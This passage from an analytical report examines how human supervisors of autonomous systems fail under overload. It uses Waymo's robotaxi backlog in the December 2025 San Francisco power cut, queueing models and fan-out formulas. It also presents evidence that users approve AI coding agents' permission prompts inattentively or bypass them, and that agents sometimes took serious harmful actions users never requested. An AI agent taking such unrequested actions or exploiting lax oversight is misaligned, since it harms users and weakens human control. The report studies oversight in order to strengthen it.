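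If the further requests come from other vehicles in the same fleet, each waiting vehicle adds requests by blocking others but also removes the requests it would have sent while driving. New requests arrive faster as the backlog grows only if each waiting vehicle adds more than it removes. In the fleet of 30, a waiting vehicle removes one request every 10 minutes and adds one every 40, so the backlog still levels off, at about 13 vehicles instead of the 10 it would reach without blocking. In the fleet of 300, a waiting vehicle removes only one request every 200 minutes and adds one every 40, so new requests arrive faster as the backlog grows. Better software makes requests rarer, which helps the operator on an ordinary day, but it also means that a stopped vehicle removes fewer of them.

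### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at them and stayed there.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software also asks a remote agent to confirm that the car may proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement issued three days after the outage, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage had caused a concentrated spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and the delays added to congestion on already full streets. Waymo had introduced the checks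 as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo (2026) gave times and numbers in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that issue permits for robotaxis. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency replied for the city two weeks later, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

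| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; the city's 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual level, and answers take longer |
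| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about 1.9 per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases someone had to retrieve it. KQED, in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, later mistook stops for cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone, so some must have stopped more than once.

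Waymo pointed out that the number of stops also includes those caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary traffic. That number therefore does not measure the backlog of confirmation requests either.

Most requests from Waymo's cars can expire without an answer, but a car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an agent responds. The requests that piled up that evening were of this second kind, and they came from cars stopped at intersections.

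### Ambulances, fire engines and the hotline

SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency thinks these figures are too low because its staff put their work ahead of keeping records.

Fire department records describe three cases in which Waymo cars hindered emergency crews. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other units. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly after 5:30 p.m., a car blocked a fire crew that was heading to a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo about it and was still on hold ten minutes after the first call.

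Waymo runs a telephone line for such calls. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on these events on 2 March 2026. Waymo's representatives apologised and, according to SFCTA, said the surge in requests had delayed answers to both the cars and the hotline. City officials objected that first responders had become a roadside assistance service. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, whereas SFMTA found at least four such incidents.

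The surge cannot explain all of these problems. By Waymo's account, confirmation requests were not unusual until about 5 p.m., but the car at the substation was already in the way at 2:20. Dispatchers started calling around 3 p.m., and Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's director of emergency management, told the committee that the trouble with the cars began almost immediately. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The hotline seems to have had too little capacity for emergencies even without a blackout. Since July 2026, a state law has required such hotlines to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

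### What Waymo has and has not disclosed

Waymo at first refused to publish the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative cited trade secrets at a utilities commission conference in January 2026. Waymo voluntarily released the number three weeks later, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted before anyone corrected them. Waymo gave the times when requests rose and service ended, but no durations.

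Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of February 2026 that an agent's answer normally reaches the car within seconds of the request. It said it plans staffing from forecasts of trips and mileage and from records of how many requests come from each city at each time of day, and that its software passes a request only to an agent certified for that type. The company withheld the number of requests as confidential, and at the hearing in March it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more agents.

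The figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide dates from February, not from the night of the power cut. In December the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and the agents also served other cities. Nobody outside the company knows how many agents were on duty that evening, certified for confirmations and free to answer requests from cars in San Francisco.

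The number of available agents would make a large difference. Suppose 200 cars are in the dark area at once, each needs a confirmation after every four minutes of driving, and each confirmation takes an agent 30 seconds. With 20 agents, about 40 cars are stopped at any time, for one minute each. With ten agents, about 120 are stopped, for six minutes each. Published figures do not show which of these cases is closer to what happened.

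Federal records do not supply the missing information. Waymo's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration include accounts of collisions, but a car that waits at an intersection without hitting anything does not result in such an account. California's utilities commission does receive detailed data on stops, but SFMTA says that Waymo's confidentiality claims prevent the city from seeing how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

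The longer transmission delay for agents abroad has little to do with the backlog. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States, and the difference of a tenth of a second is negligible when cars stand still for two minutes or more. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood criticised Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the longer delay as a safety risk.

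### Overload or feedback?

The requests coincided because they had a common cause, which can explain the backlog without feedback or slower agents. The number of waiting cars would grow while requests for confirmation came in faster than the agents could answer them, until enough cars had stopped to slow the requests.

There is still good reason to suspect feedback. According to Waymo's filing, waiting cars contributed to congestion, and congestion caused some of the recorded stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that agents might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A quarter of the incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless vehicle. Nobody can calculate *g* without knowing whether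 blocked cars sent requests of their own, and that is unknown.

Calls from outside the company are better documented. In the ambulance case, staff called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. A faster response would have made the second call unnecessary. Repeated calls like this added to the dispatchers' work on a day when they were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They may also have added to the remote agents' work, depending on who answers the hotline. Waymo includes the senior agents who deal with law enforcement and coordinate towing in the 70, so some overlap is likely. But 31 calls are few compared with 1,593 stops, even if each call took much longer to resolve than a stop.

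The end of the evening does not show whether the backlog had passed a tipping point. Reports to the city were most frequent after Waymo had suspended its service, as one would expect if the backlog had outlasted its cause. But the cause was still present, because the signals were still dark and cars returning to their depots had to cross them. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, and some residents may have reported stopped cars late. Evidence of a tipping point would be a backlog that persisted after requests from dark signals had returned to normal, and Waymo intervened before anyone could observe that.

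Nothing in the published record shows that individual agents slowed down, since queueing alone can lengthen response times. Waymo's letter to the senator says that the company logs every interaction and judges agents partly by their handling time, so it could check for a slowdown by comparing handling times before and after 5 p.m. It has not published such a comparison.

Overload of the remote agents may not be the whole explanation either. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that mobile phone networks failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing does not mention this, and its letter says cars that lose contact can keep driving until they find a place to pull over, which fits poorly with cars standing at intersections. A weak connection could still have lengthened each exchange, reducing the agents' capacity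 without tiring them. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that the cars may have rejected the agents' advice, or that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have caused "spiraling delays" beyond those due to a shortage of agents. He called this speculation. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

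Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of original requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to consult an agent at a dark signal, its director of product management explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An internal alert also warns staff when confirmation requests suddenly increase. Both changes are specific to failed traffic lights, and other events can still affect many cars at once. Waymo cars were caught up in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its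 service again in November when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

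## Why a short queue can hide overload

Operators can keep a queue short by giving each task less care, so its length is a poor measure of how well they supervise. In San Francisco the overload was easy to see because cars waiting for an answer from remote agents stood at intersections. If the agents had kept up by confirming each crossing after a glance, which nothing suggests they did, response times would have stayed normal, and the only sign of trouble would have been an occasional car driving on when it should have waited.

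### Seven responses to overload

Rudolph and Repenning took a list of seven responses to overload from Miller's 1978 survey. The table adapts their definitions to an operator who answers requests and adds the likely effect on the queue.

| Response | What the operator does | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Ignores some requests | Shorter queue if ignored requests disappear from the list, but the work stays undone |
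| Error | Handles some requests wrongly | Shorter queue until someone notices, but the work stays undone |
| Queuing | Puts off some requests in favour of others | Same length |
| Filtering | Attends to important requests first | Same length, but less harm from waiting |
| Abstracting | Skips over details | Shorter queue, with no loss if the details did not matter |
| Chunking | Resolves requests in groups | Shorter queue, with no loss if the requests are alike |
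| Escape | Reduces the rate at which requests arrive | Shorter queue, but someone else must do the work or nobody does |

Rudolph and Repenning count filtering, abstracting and chunking as ways of raising capacity. Chunking fits that description best, because if twelve cars are waiting at the same dark intersection, an agent could look at it once and answer all twelve. Filtering only changes the order of the work, so the operator finishes no more tasks than before unless the unimportant ones lapse in the meantime. Abstracting saves time on every task, but an operator often can't tell which details matter without looking at them.

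In the 2002 model, ignored and mishandled tasks stay in the backlog, but on a real screen, clicking "approve" removes a request whether or not the operator has read it.

Escape can shorten a queue and still be costly. Rudolph and Repenning describe a night on an aircraft carrier when five planes were on final approach, three of them with mechanical trouble. The plane in the worst condition was eventually ordered to an airfield on land, and the others landed safely. The diverted plane ran out of fuel and was lost, at a cost of at least $38 million, though its crew ejected unhurt.

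### Equal queues, unequal care

This example uses invented numbers. A reviewer receives 30 requests an hour from software agents, spends two minutes on each and catches 90% of the faulty ones. When the rate rises to 60 an hour, the reviewer spends one minute on each and catches 60%. In both cases, 5% of requests are faulty and the reviewer never rejects a sound one.

| Per hour | 30 requests | 60 requests |
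|---|---|---|
| Requests left at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty requests | 1.5 | 3 |
| Faults caught | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| Faults missed | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Share of requests approved | 95.5% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 29.85 | 58.8 |

Missed faults rise eightfold because there are twice as many faulty requests and the reviewer misses four times the share of them. A manager cannot see this in the figures they are likely to have. The queue is empty, the reviewer catches more faults than before, and the approval rate has risen by only 1.5 percentage points.

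Even Siew's useful throughput, which counts correct decisions, nearly doubles. This measure counts approving a harmless request the same as stopping a dangerous one, and most requests are harmless.

A reviewer who spent two minutes on every request would finish 30 of the 60 that arrive each hour, so the backlog would grow by 30 an hour. Provided that no request goes ahead without approval, this reviewer would still miss only 0.15 faults an hour and would be a better safeguard than the reviewer with the shorter queue.

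### How haste causes errors

Research on operator queues often describes a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. Savla and colleagues apply it to an operator who must classify a target as friend or foe. The operator starts without a preference and accumulates evidence, which moves a running total up or down. On average the total drifts towards the correct answer, but noise pushes it both ways. The operator decides when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

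For thresholds at an equal distance from the start, the model gives two standard results:

**error rate = 1 / [1 + exp(2Az/c²)]**

**mean decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)**

Here *A* is the drift, *z* the distance to each threshold and *c* the strength of the noise. In the table, *c* is 1 and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Operator | Drift | Threshold | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
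| Unhurried | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Distracted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 27% |

A hurried operator decides on less evidence, while a distracted one gathers evidence more slowly. Both make the same number of errors, but compared with an unhurried operator, the hurried one takes 70% less time and the distracted one takes 21% more, so only distraction lengthens the queue. Savla and colleagues keep the evidence thresholds for decisions fixed, so in their model overload causes delays but never makes operators hurry.

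A reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may also expect the next one to be harmless, and so start closer to the threshold for judging it "safe". If the unhurried operator in the table started halfway to that threshold, the chance of recognising a dangerous request would drop from 88% to 64%.

### How long to spend on each task

Srivastava and colleagues ask how an operator should divide time among waiting tasks. They assume that the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. One version, known as Pew's model, is

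**chance of catching a fault = p / [1 + exp(b − at)]**

where *t* is the time spent. With *p* = 0.91, *a* = 3.84 and *b* = 3.18, the curve fits the invented reviewer, who catches 60% of faults in one minute and 90% in two. The right-hand column assumes that another request is always waiting.

| Minutes per request | Requests per hour | Faults caught | Faults caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 20% | 1.21 |
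| 0.75 | 80 | 39% | 1.55 |
| 1 | 60 | 60% | 1.80 |
| 1.15 | 52 | 71% | 1.84 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 85% | 1.69 |
| 2 | 30 | 90% | 1.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 91% | 0.91 |

Suppose 120 requests arrive in an hour, six of them faulty. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request catches 1.21 faults on average, while one who spends about 70 seconds on each of 52 requests and skips the other 68 catches 1.84. Srivastava and colleagues prove that when tasks are identical and total time is fixed, it is best to divide the time equally among some of the tasks and skip the rest.

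They also consider a queue in which every waiting task loses value. The operator should then stop looking at a task once another second would add less value through better accuracy than all the open tasks together would lose through the delay. Suppose each open request loses a twentieth of a correct decision's value per minute. The invented reviewer should spend 116 seconds on a request if it is the only one open, 88 seconds if five are open and 72 seconds if eleven are open. With twelve open, the reviewer should skip one, because a look short enough to be worth the delay would be too short to find much.

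This advice is for an ideal operator and depends on how the model scores mistakes. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses none, so approving a disastrous request scores the same as skipping a task. The selective reviewer with 120 requests misses 0.76 faults an hour if the system refuses skipped requests, but 4.2 if it lets them through, which is not much better than the 4.8 missed by the reviewer who rushes everything.

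### When missed faults come back

Suppose each fault the hypothetical reviewer misses comes back a week later and takes the same reviewer 20 minutes to repair. Repairs take three minutes of each hour at 30 requests an hour, and 24 minutes at 60 requests an hour.

The reviewer then has 36 minutes for the next 60 requests. If the reviewer still empties the queue, each request gets 36 seconds, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 27% on the curve above. The following week, repairs take 44 minutes of each hour, which leaves 16 seconds per request, and the catch rate falls to 9%. The queue is still empty at the end of every hour, so its length doesn't show that supervision is failing.

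Many faults never come back as work for the person who missed them. Another team may have to make the repair, and that team's backlog grows instead. No later task can undo a leaked password or an attack on the wrong target, and such harm adds nothing to the queue.

### Approving an agent's actions

Permission requests from programming agents provide some of the most direct evidence of how carefully people check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But the approval rate alone can't show whether they were careless with permissions, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved refusal.

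Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped only about 5%.

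The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify making its automated check the default. The decline over a session is consistent with repetition reducing attention, but it could also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment had no queue and did not vary how many requests were waiting or how much time the testers had. It therefore shows how badly people can check without time pressure, but does not measure the additional effect of a backlog.

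Many users avoid approval prompts, a response to overload that Miller called escape. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. A count of pending approvals would be low for these users because they no longer receive the requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, though, and may have used the two modes for different work.

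### Code review after output doubled

Code review comes closer to a true backlog. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a colleague usually reviews before the team merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, each developer was submitting, on average, 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total had risen 3.1-fold because more developers were also active, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

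| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. These figures show less recorded scrutiny, but they do not measure attention, because a reviewer may read a pull request carefully and find nothing to criticise.

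Overall delays gave a misleading picture of the recovery. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to completion, and this threshold came back down in early 2026. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review. This was partly deliberate, since the company began approving some changes automatically late in the period.

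Coarse measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes ("reverts") fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once the analysis accounted for how busy they were.

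These measures would have shown a large, sudden increase in faults that people noticed and undid quickly. They provide little information about faults that take a year to surface, security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or code that has become harder to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because more lenient review raises it. In the invented example, missed faults rise from 0.5% to 2% of all requests. If one in ten of them led to a revert, the revert rate would rise by only 0.15 percentage points, which normal monthly variation could easily hide.

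There is also evidence that reviewers take care with AI-written pull requests. After correction for size, these received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 study of agents' pull requests, likewise found more comments on the work of four out of five agents than on human work, although teams merged the agents' changes faster on average. The study suggests that these changes may be smaller and easier to assess.

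Scrutiny varies widely between projects. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a steady human review rate of about 80% for pull requests without detectable AI use. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among repositories active throughout, their rate fell only to 40%.

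The same study finds fewer human comments per thousand lines of code in all types of pull request and describes this as a sign of reduced attention. Longer pull requests could also lower this rate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so comments per line would have dropped even if reviewers had written as many comments on each pull request as before.

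### Are the skipped checks needed?

Checking less does not necessarily reduce safety. Anthropic thinks most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, and a user loses nothing by approving those without reading them. An overloaded user who does this may be filtering well.

The invented reviewer could work this way, spending ten seconds on each of the 40 requests out of 60 that look routine and two minutes on each of the other 20. The work would then take 47 minutes instead of 60. If all three faulty requests are among the 20, the reviewer misses 0.3 faults an hour instead of 1.2. But if one of the three looks routine and the reviewer misses it, the rate returns to 1.2. The benefit depends on whether dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

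A human check can also be redundant because something else catches the same faults. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. Using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the automated check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, so a second check may fail in the same cases as the first.

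This supports replacing inattentive approval, but it does not show how much an attentive reviewer would add. Anthropic says that its automated check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Measuring care directly

Rudolph and Repenning suggest that managers could recognise an approaching collapse by a growing backlog and a completion rate that rises and then falls. Operators who cut corners under pressure would not produce this pattern, because they keep completing tasks and the backlog stays short. Siew found that workload raised the error rate of some participants and changed the speed of others, which is another reason to measure errors separately from the backlog.

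Planting faults is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. A manager can slip known faulty requests into the normal stream, make sure that approving them has no effect, and compare the results in quiet and busy hours. Even ten planted faults give some evidence about a reviewer, since one who catches 90% of faults has a 93% chance of finding at least eight, while one who catches 60% has a 17% chance. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and they add to the workload whose effect they are meant to measure. Reviewers who know about them may also become more careful.

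To estimate how many real faults are hidden among routine requests, a second reviewer with enough time has to check a random sample of all approvals. Planted faults can't show this. The sample must be large because missed faults are rare. Among 1,000 approvals, the hurried reviewer in the example would have let through about 21 faulty requests and the careful one about five. Among 100, the hurried reviewer would have let through about two and the careful one either one or none. The second reviewer will also miss some faults, especially if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds.

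Later corrections are easier to collect, because teams often record repairs and incidents anyway. To link them to overload, a manager would have to trace each correction to the original approval and note how many requests were waiting when it was given. Recent approvals tend to look better than old ones because their faults have had less time to surface, so corrections should be counted over the same number of weeks after each approval.

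## How many systems one person can supervise

Someone has to decide how many systems each operator can supervise without rushing or falling far behind. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run effectively the "fan-out". It is easy to calculate from averages, but averages don't account for times when many robots need help at once.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with how long a robot can do without attention. Neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably when the operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. For a vehicle that stops and sends a request, interaction time is simply the service time. Each robot takes up a fixed share of the operator's attention:

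**attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)**

Fan-out is 1 divided by this share, which gives

**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Suppose each vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. The formula gives 10 / 0.5 + 1, or 21 vehicles. One is always getting help while the other 20 run, so the operator is constantly busy. If a manager limits utilization to 70%, the operator can supervise only 14 vehicles. Those 14 need 7 minutes of help in every 10.5-minute cycle, which is 67% utilization, and a fifteenth would raise it to 71%.

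A fleet of 21 works this smoothly only if the requests arrive in perfect rotation. If running times and service times vary randomly, as in the simple queue in the background section, an average of 3.6 of the 21 vehicles are stopped, and each stop lasts about two minutes instead of 30 seconds. In a fleet of 14, an average of 1.4 vehicles are stopped, and each stop lasts a little over a minute. The seven additional vehicles increase the average number moving by less than five.

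Olsen and Goodrich expected such a plateau and proposed using it to measure fan-out. The experimenter adds robots one at a time until adding another no longer improves the result. This takes many trials, so Olsen and Goodrich also suggest giving an operator more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any time. Both measurements can come out low for reasons unrelated to the operator. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot is useless however good the operator is, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way.

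The two times in the formula also depend partly on each other. A robot that drives at half speed needs attention half as often but gets half as much done. Detailed instructions can let a robot work alone for longer, but they take longer to write. People who don't trust a robot step in before it needs them, which shortens the neglect time in practice. Interaction takes more effort as the fleet grows, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. A fan-out calculated from a test with one robot is therefore likely to be too high.

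### The correction for waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits before the operator attends to it:

**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each vehicle in the example waits one minute on average, in the queue or unnoticed, the fan-out drops from 21 to 7.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Three participants used each of four versions of the planning software, and everyone completed one session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Time lost because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. They counted time as lost in the first way only when a drone needed attention and the operator was not working on anything else, so the operator could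 have used that time to finish tasks.

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, which fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. People using the version that highlighted future busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them could not manage even their four drones. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed attention. With only three people per version, the ranking is uncertain, but the result suggests that a tool that predicts overload may not reduce it.

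The corrected formula counts a minute in the queue as a minute of the operator's time, although the operator spends that minute helping another vehicle, so it is stricter than a limit on utilization. Waiting time also depends on fleet size, so a calculation for twenty drones cannot simply use a wait measured with four. In the example with random times, vehicles in a fleet of 14 wait 36 seconds each on average, and with that wait the formula allows only 10 vehicles. When the formula uses each fleet's own average wait, the largest fleet it allows is 11. Cummings and Mitchell described the formula as an upper limit and did not intend it to predict an exact number.

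Later simulations include more of these dependencies. In the one Donmez and colleagues built, the delay in noticing a vehicle grows with utilization, which made the simulation reproduce their experiment more accurately and improved its predictions for other team structures. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Meckeci and colleagues, 2014) simulates mixed teams of vehicles. Performance there depends on both the make-up of the team and the operator's strategy for dividing attention, neither of which can be reduced to a single number of vehicles per person.

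### Requests with a shared cause

If all 14 vehicles in the example need help at the same moment, the last one waits 6.5 minutes before the operator starts helping it. In the random version of the example, where requests are independent, all 14 are stopped at once for less than a second a year.

A gust front, a failed phone network or a software fault can stop all 14 vehicles at once. If this happens once a month, it adds 14 requests to the roughly 54,000 that the fleet sends in a month of continuous operation, an increase of less than 0.03%. Neglect time, interaction time, average utilization and fan-out stay practically the same, but the last vehicle served in each such event waits 6.5 minutes.

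Whether 14 vehicles per operator is acceptable therefore depends on how harmful that wait is. It may not matter for drones that can land by themselves, but it may be too long for cars in traffic, even if the average wait over the month is 36 seconds. The power cut of December 2025 was a much larger event of this kind.

### Sizing a reserve

To decide how much spare capacity to keep, a manager has to choose three figures: the largest plausible burst of tasks, the longest acceptable time from request to answer, and the time allowed for clearing the backlog. If the whole burst arrives at once and operators work in order of arrival, two conditions follow:

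**capacity ≥ usual arrival rate + extra tasks / clearing time**

**capacity ≥ extra tasks / longest acceptable time to an answer**

The team needs the larger of the two. In the ten-minute burst from the background section, 20 extra tasks were waiting while new ones arrived at 1.5 a minute. To clear the 20 within ten minutes, the team has to finish 2 a minute on top of the usual 1.5, for a total capacity of 3.5 a minute. At that capacity, it is busy only 43% of the time on ordinary days. The table gives the results for other capacities, assuming all 20 tasks arrive at once.

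| Capacity (tasks per minute) | Utilization on ordinary days | Time to clear the backlog (min) | Longest time to an answer (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 2.14 | 70% | 31 | 9.3 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 43% | 10 | 5.7 |
| 5.5 | 27% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 15% | 2.4 | 2 |

A team that keeps to the 70% limit needs half an hour to recover from this burst. Answering every request within two minutes would require five operators who can each finish 2 tasks a minute, although one of them could handle the ordinary work.

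The calculation assumes that operators keep their normal speed. If pressure slows them by 30%, as in the earlier example of a backlog that never clears, a team that must finish 3.5 tasks a minute during the burst needs a normal capacity of 5 a minute. Its utilization on ordinary days then falls to 30%. The burst also grows if waiting requests cause further requests.

The size of the largest plausible burst is the hardest figure to choose, because past averages are a poor guide to it. It is easier to start from the number of vehicles that one event could affect. On the day of the power cut, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. If a quarter of them had needed a 30-second answer at the same moment, answering them all within two minutes would have required about 52 available agents. Two months later, Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet. The quarter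 and the 30 seconds are invented, but a company can replace them with figures from its own logs.

Operators held in reserve add to the wage bill, and they may also respond slowly to a burst of tasks. Cummings and Mitchell note that people also lose track of a situation when they have too little to do, through boredom and complacency. One way around this is to give reserve operators work they can stop at any moment, such as reviewing old recordings. After the power cut, Cummings said that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to a Reuters story that Insurance Journal reprinted.

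### Sharing operators between fleets

In pooling, several operators answer requests from one common queue. This helps a small team make better use of its spare capacity, as long as the vehicles do not all need help for the same reason.

Suppose ten operators each supervise their own group of vehicles. Each group sends 1.5 requests a minute, and each operator can finish 2. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the same ten operators share all the vehicles. The first row assumes the random arrivals and service times of the simple queue, and the other two rows ignore random variation.

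| Situation | Separate operators | Pool of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait on an ordinary day | 90 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Time to clear 20 extra tasks in one group | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to clear 20 extra tasks in every group | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

On an ordinary day, one operator is often idle while another has a queue, and pooling lets the idle operator take tasks from that queue. All ten operators can work on a burst that affects a single group, but if a burst affects every group, no operator is idle and the pool takes as long to clear it as separate operators would.

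A company gains most by pooling operators across places that are unlikely to have trouble at the same time. A blackout in San Francisco does not affect traffic lights in Phoenix, so operators in a shared pool can help with the extra requests from San Francisco. Pooling helps less with a faulty software update that reaches both cities at once. When one type of request surges, only the operators certified for it can help.

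Pooling also has drawbacks that the queueing calculation leaves out. An operator who takes over an unfamiliar vehicle needs time to understand its situation, and two operators may work on the same problem or each assume the other is handling it. McDonald's *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* presents a queueing simulation for teams of operators and vehicles that includes the operators' strategy for switching between vehicles, and checks its predictions against data from an experiment with people. Such a simulation can estimate how much of the benefit of pooling remains once operators lose time by switching.

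### One commander and about a hundred robots

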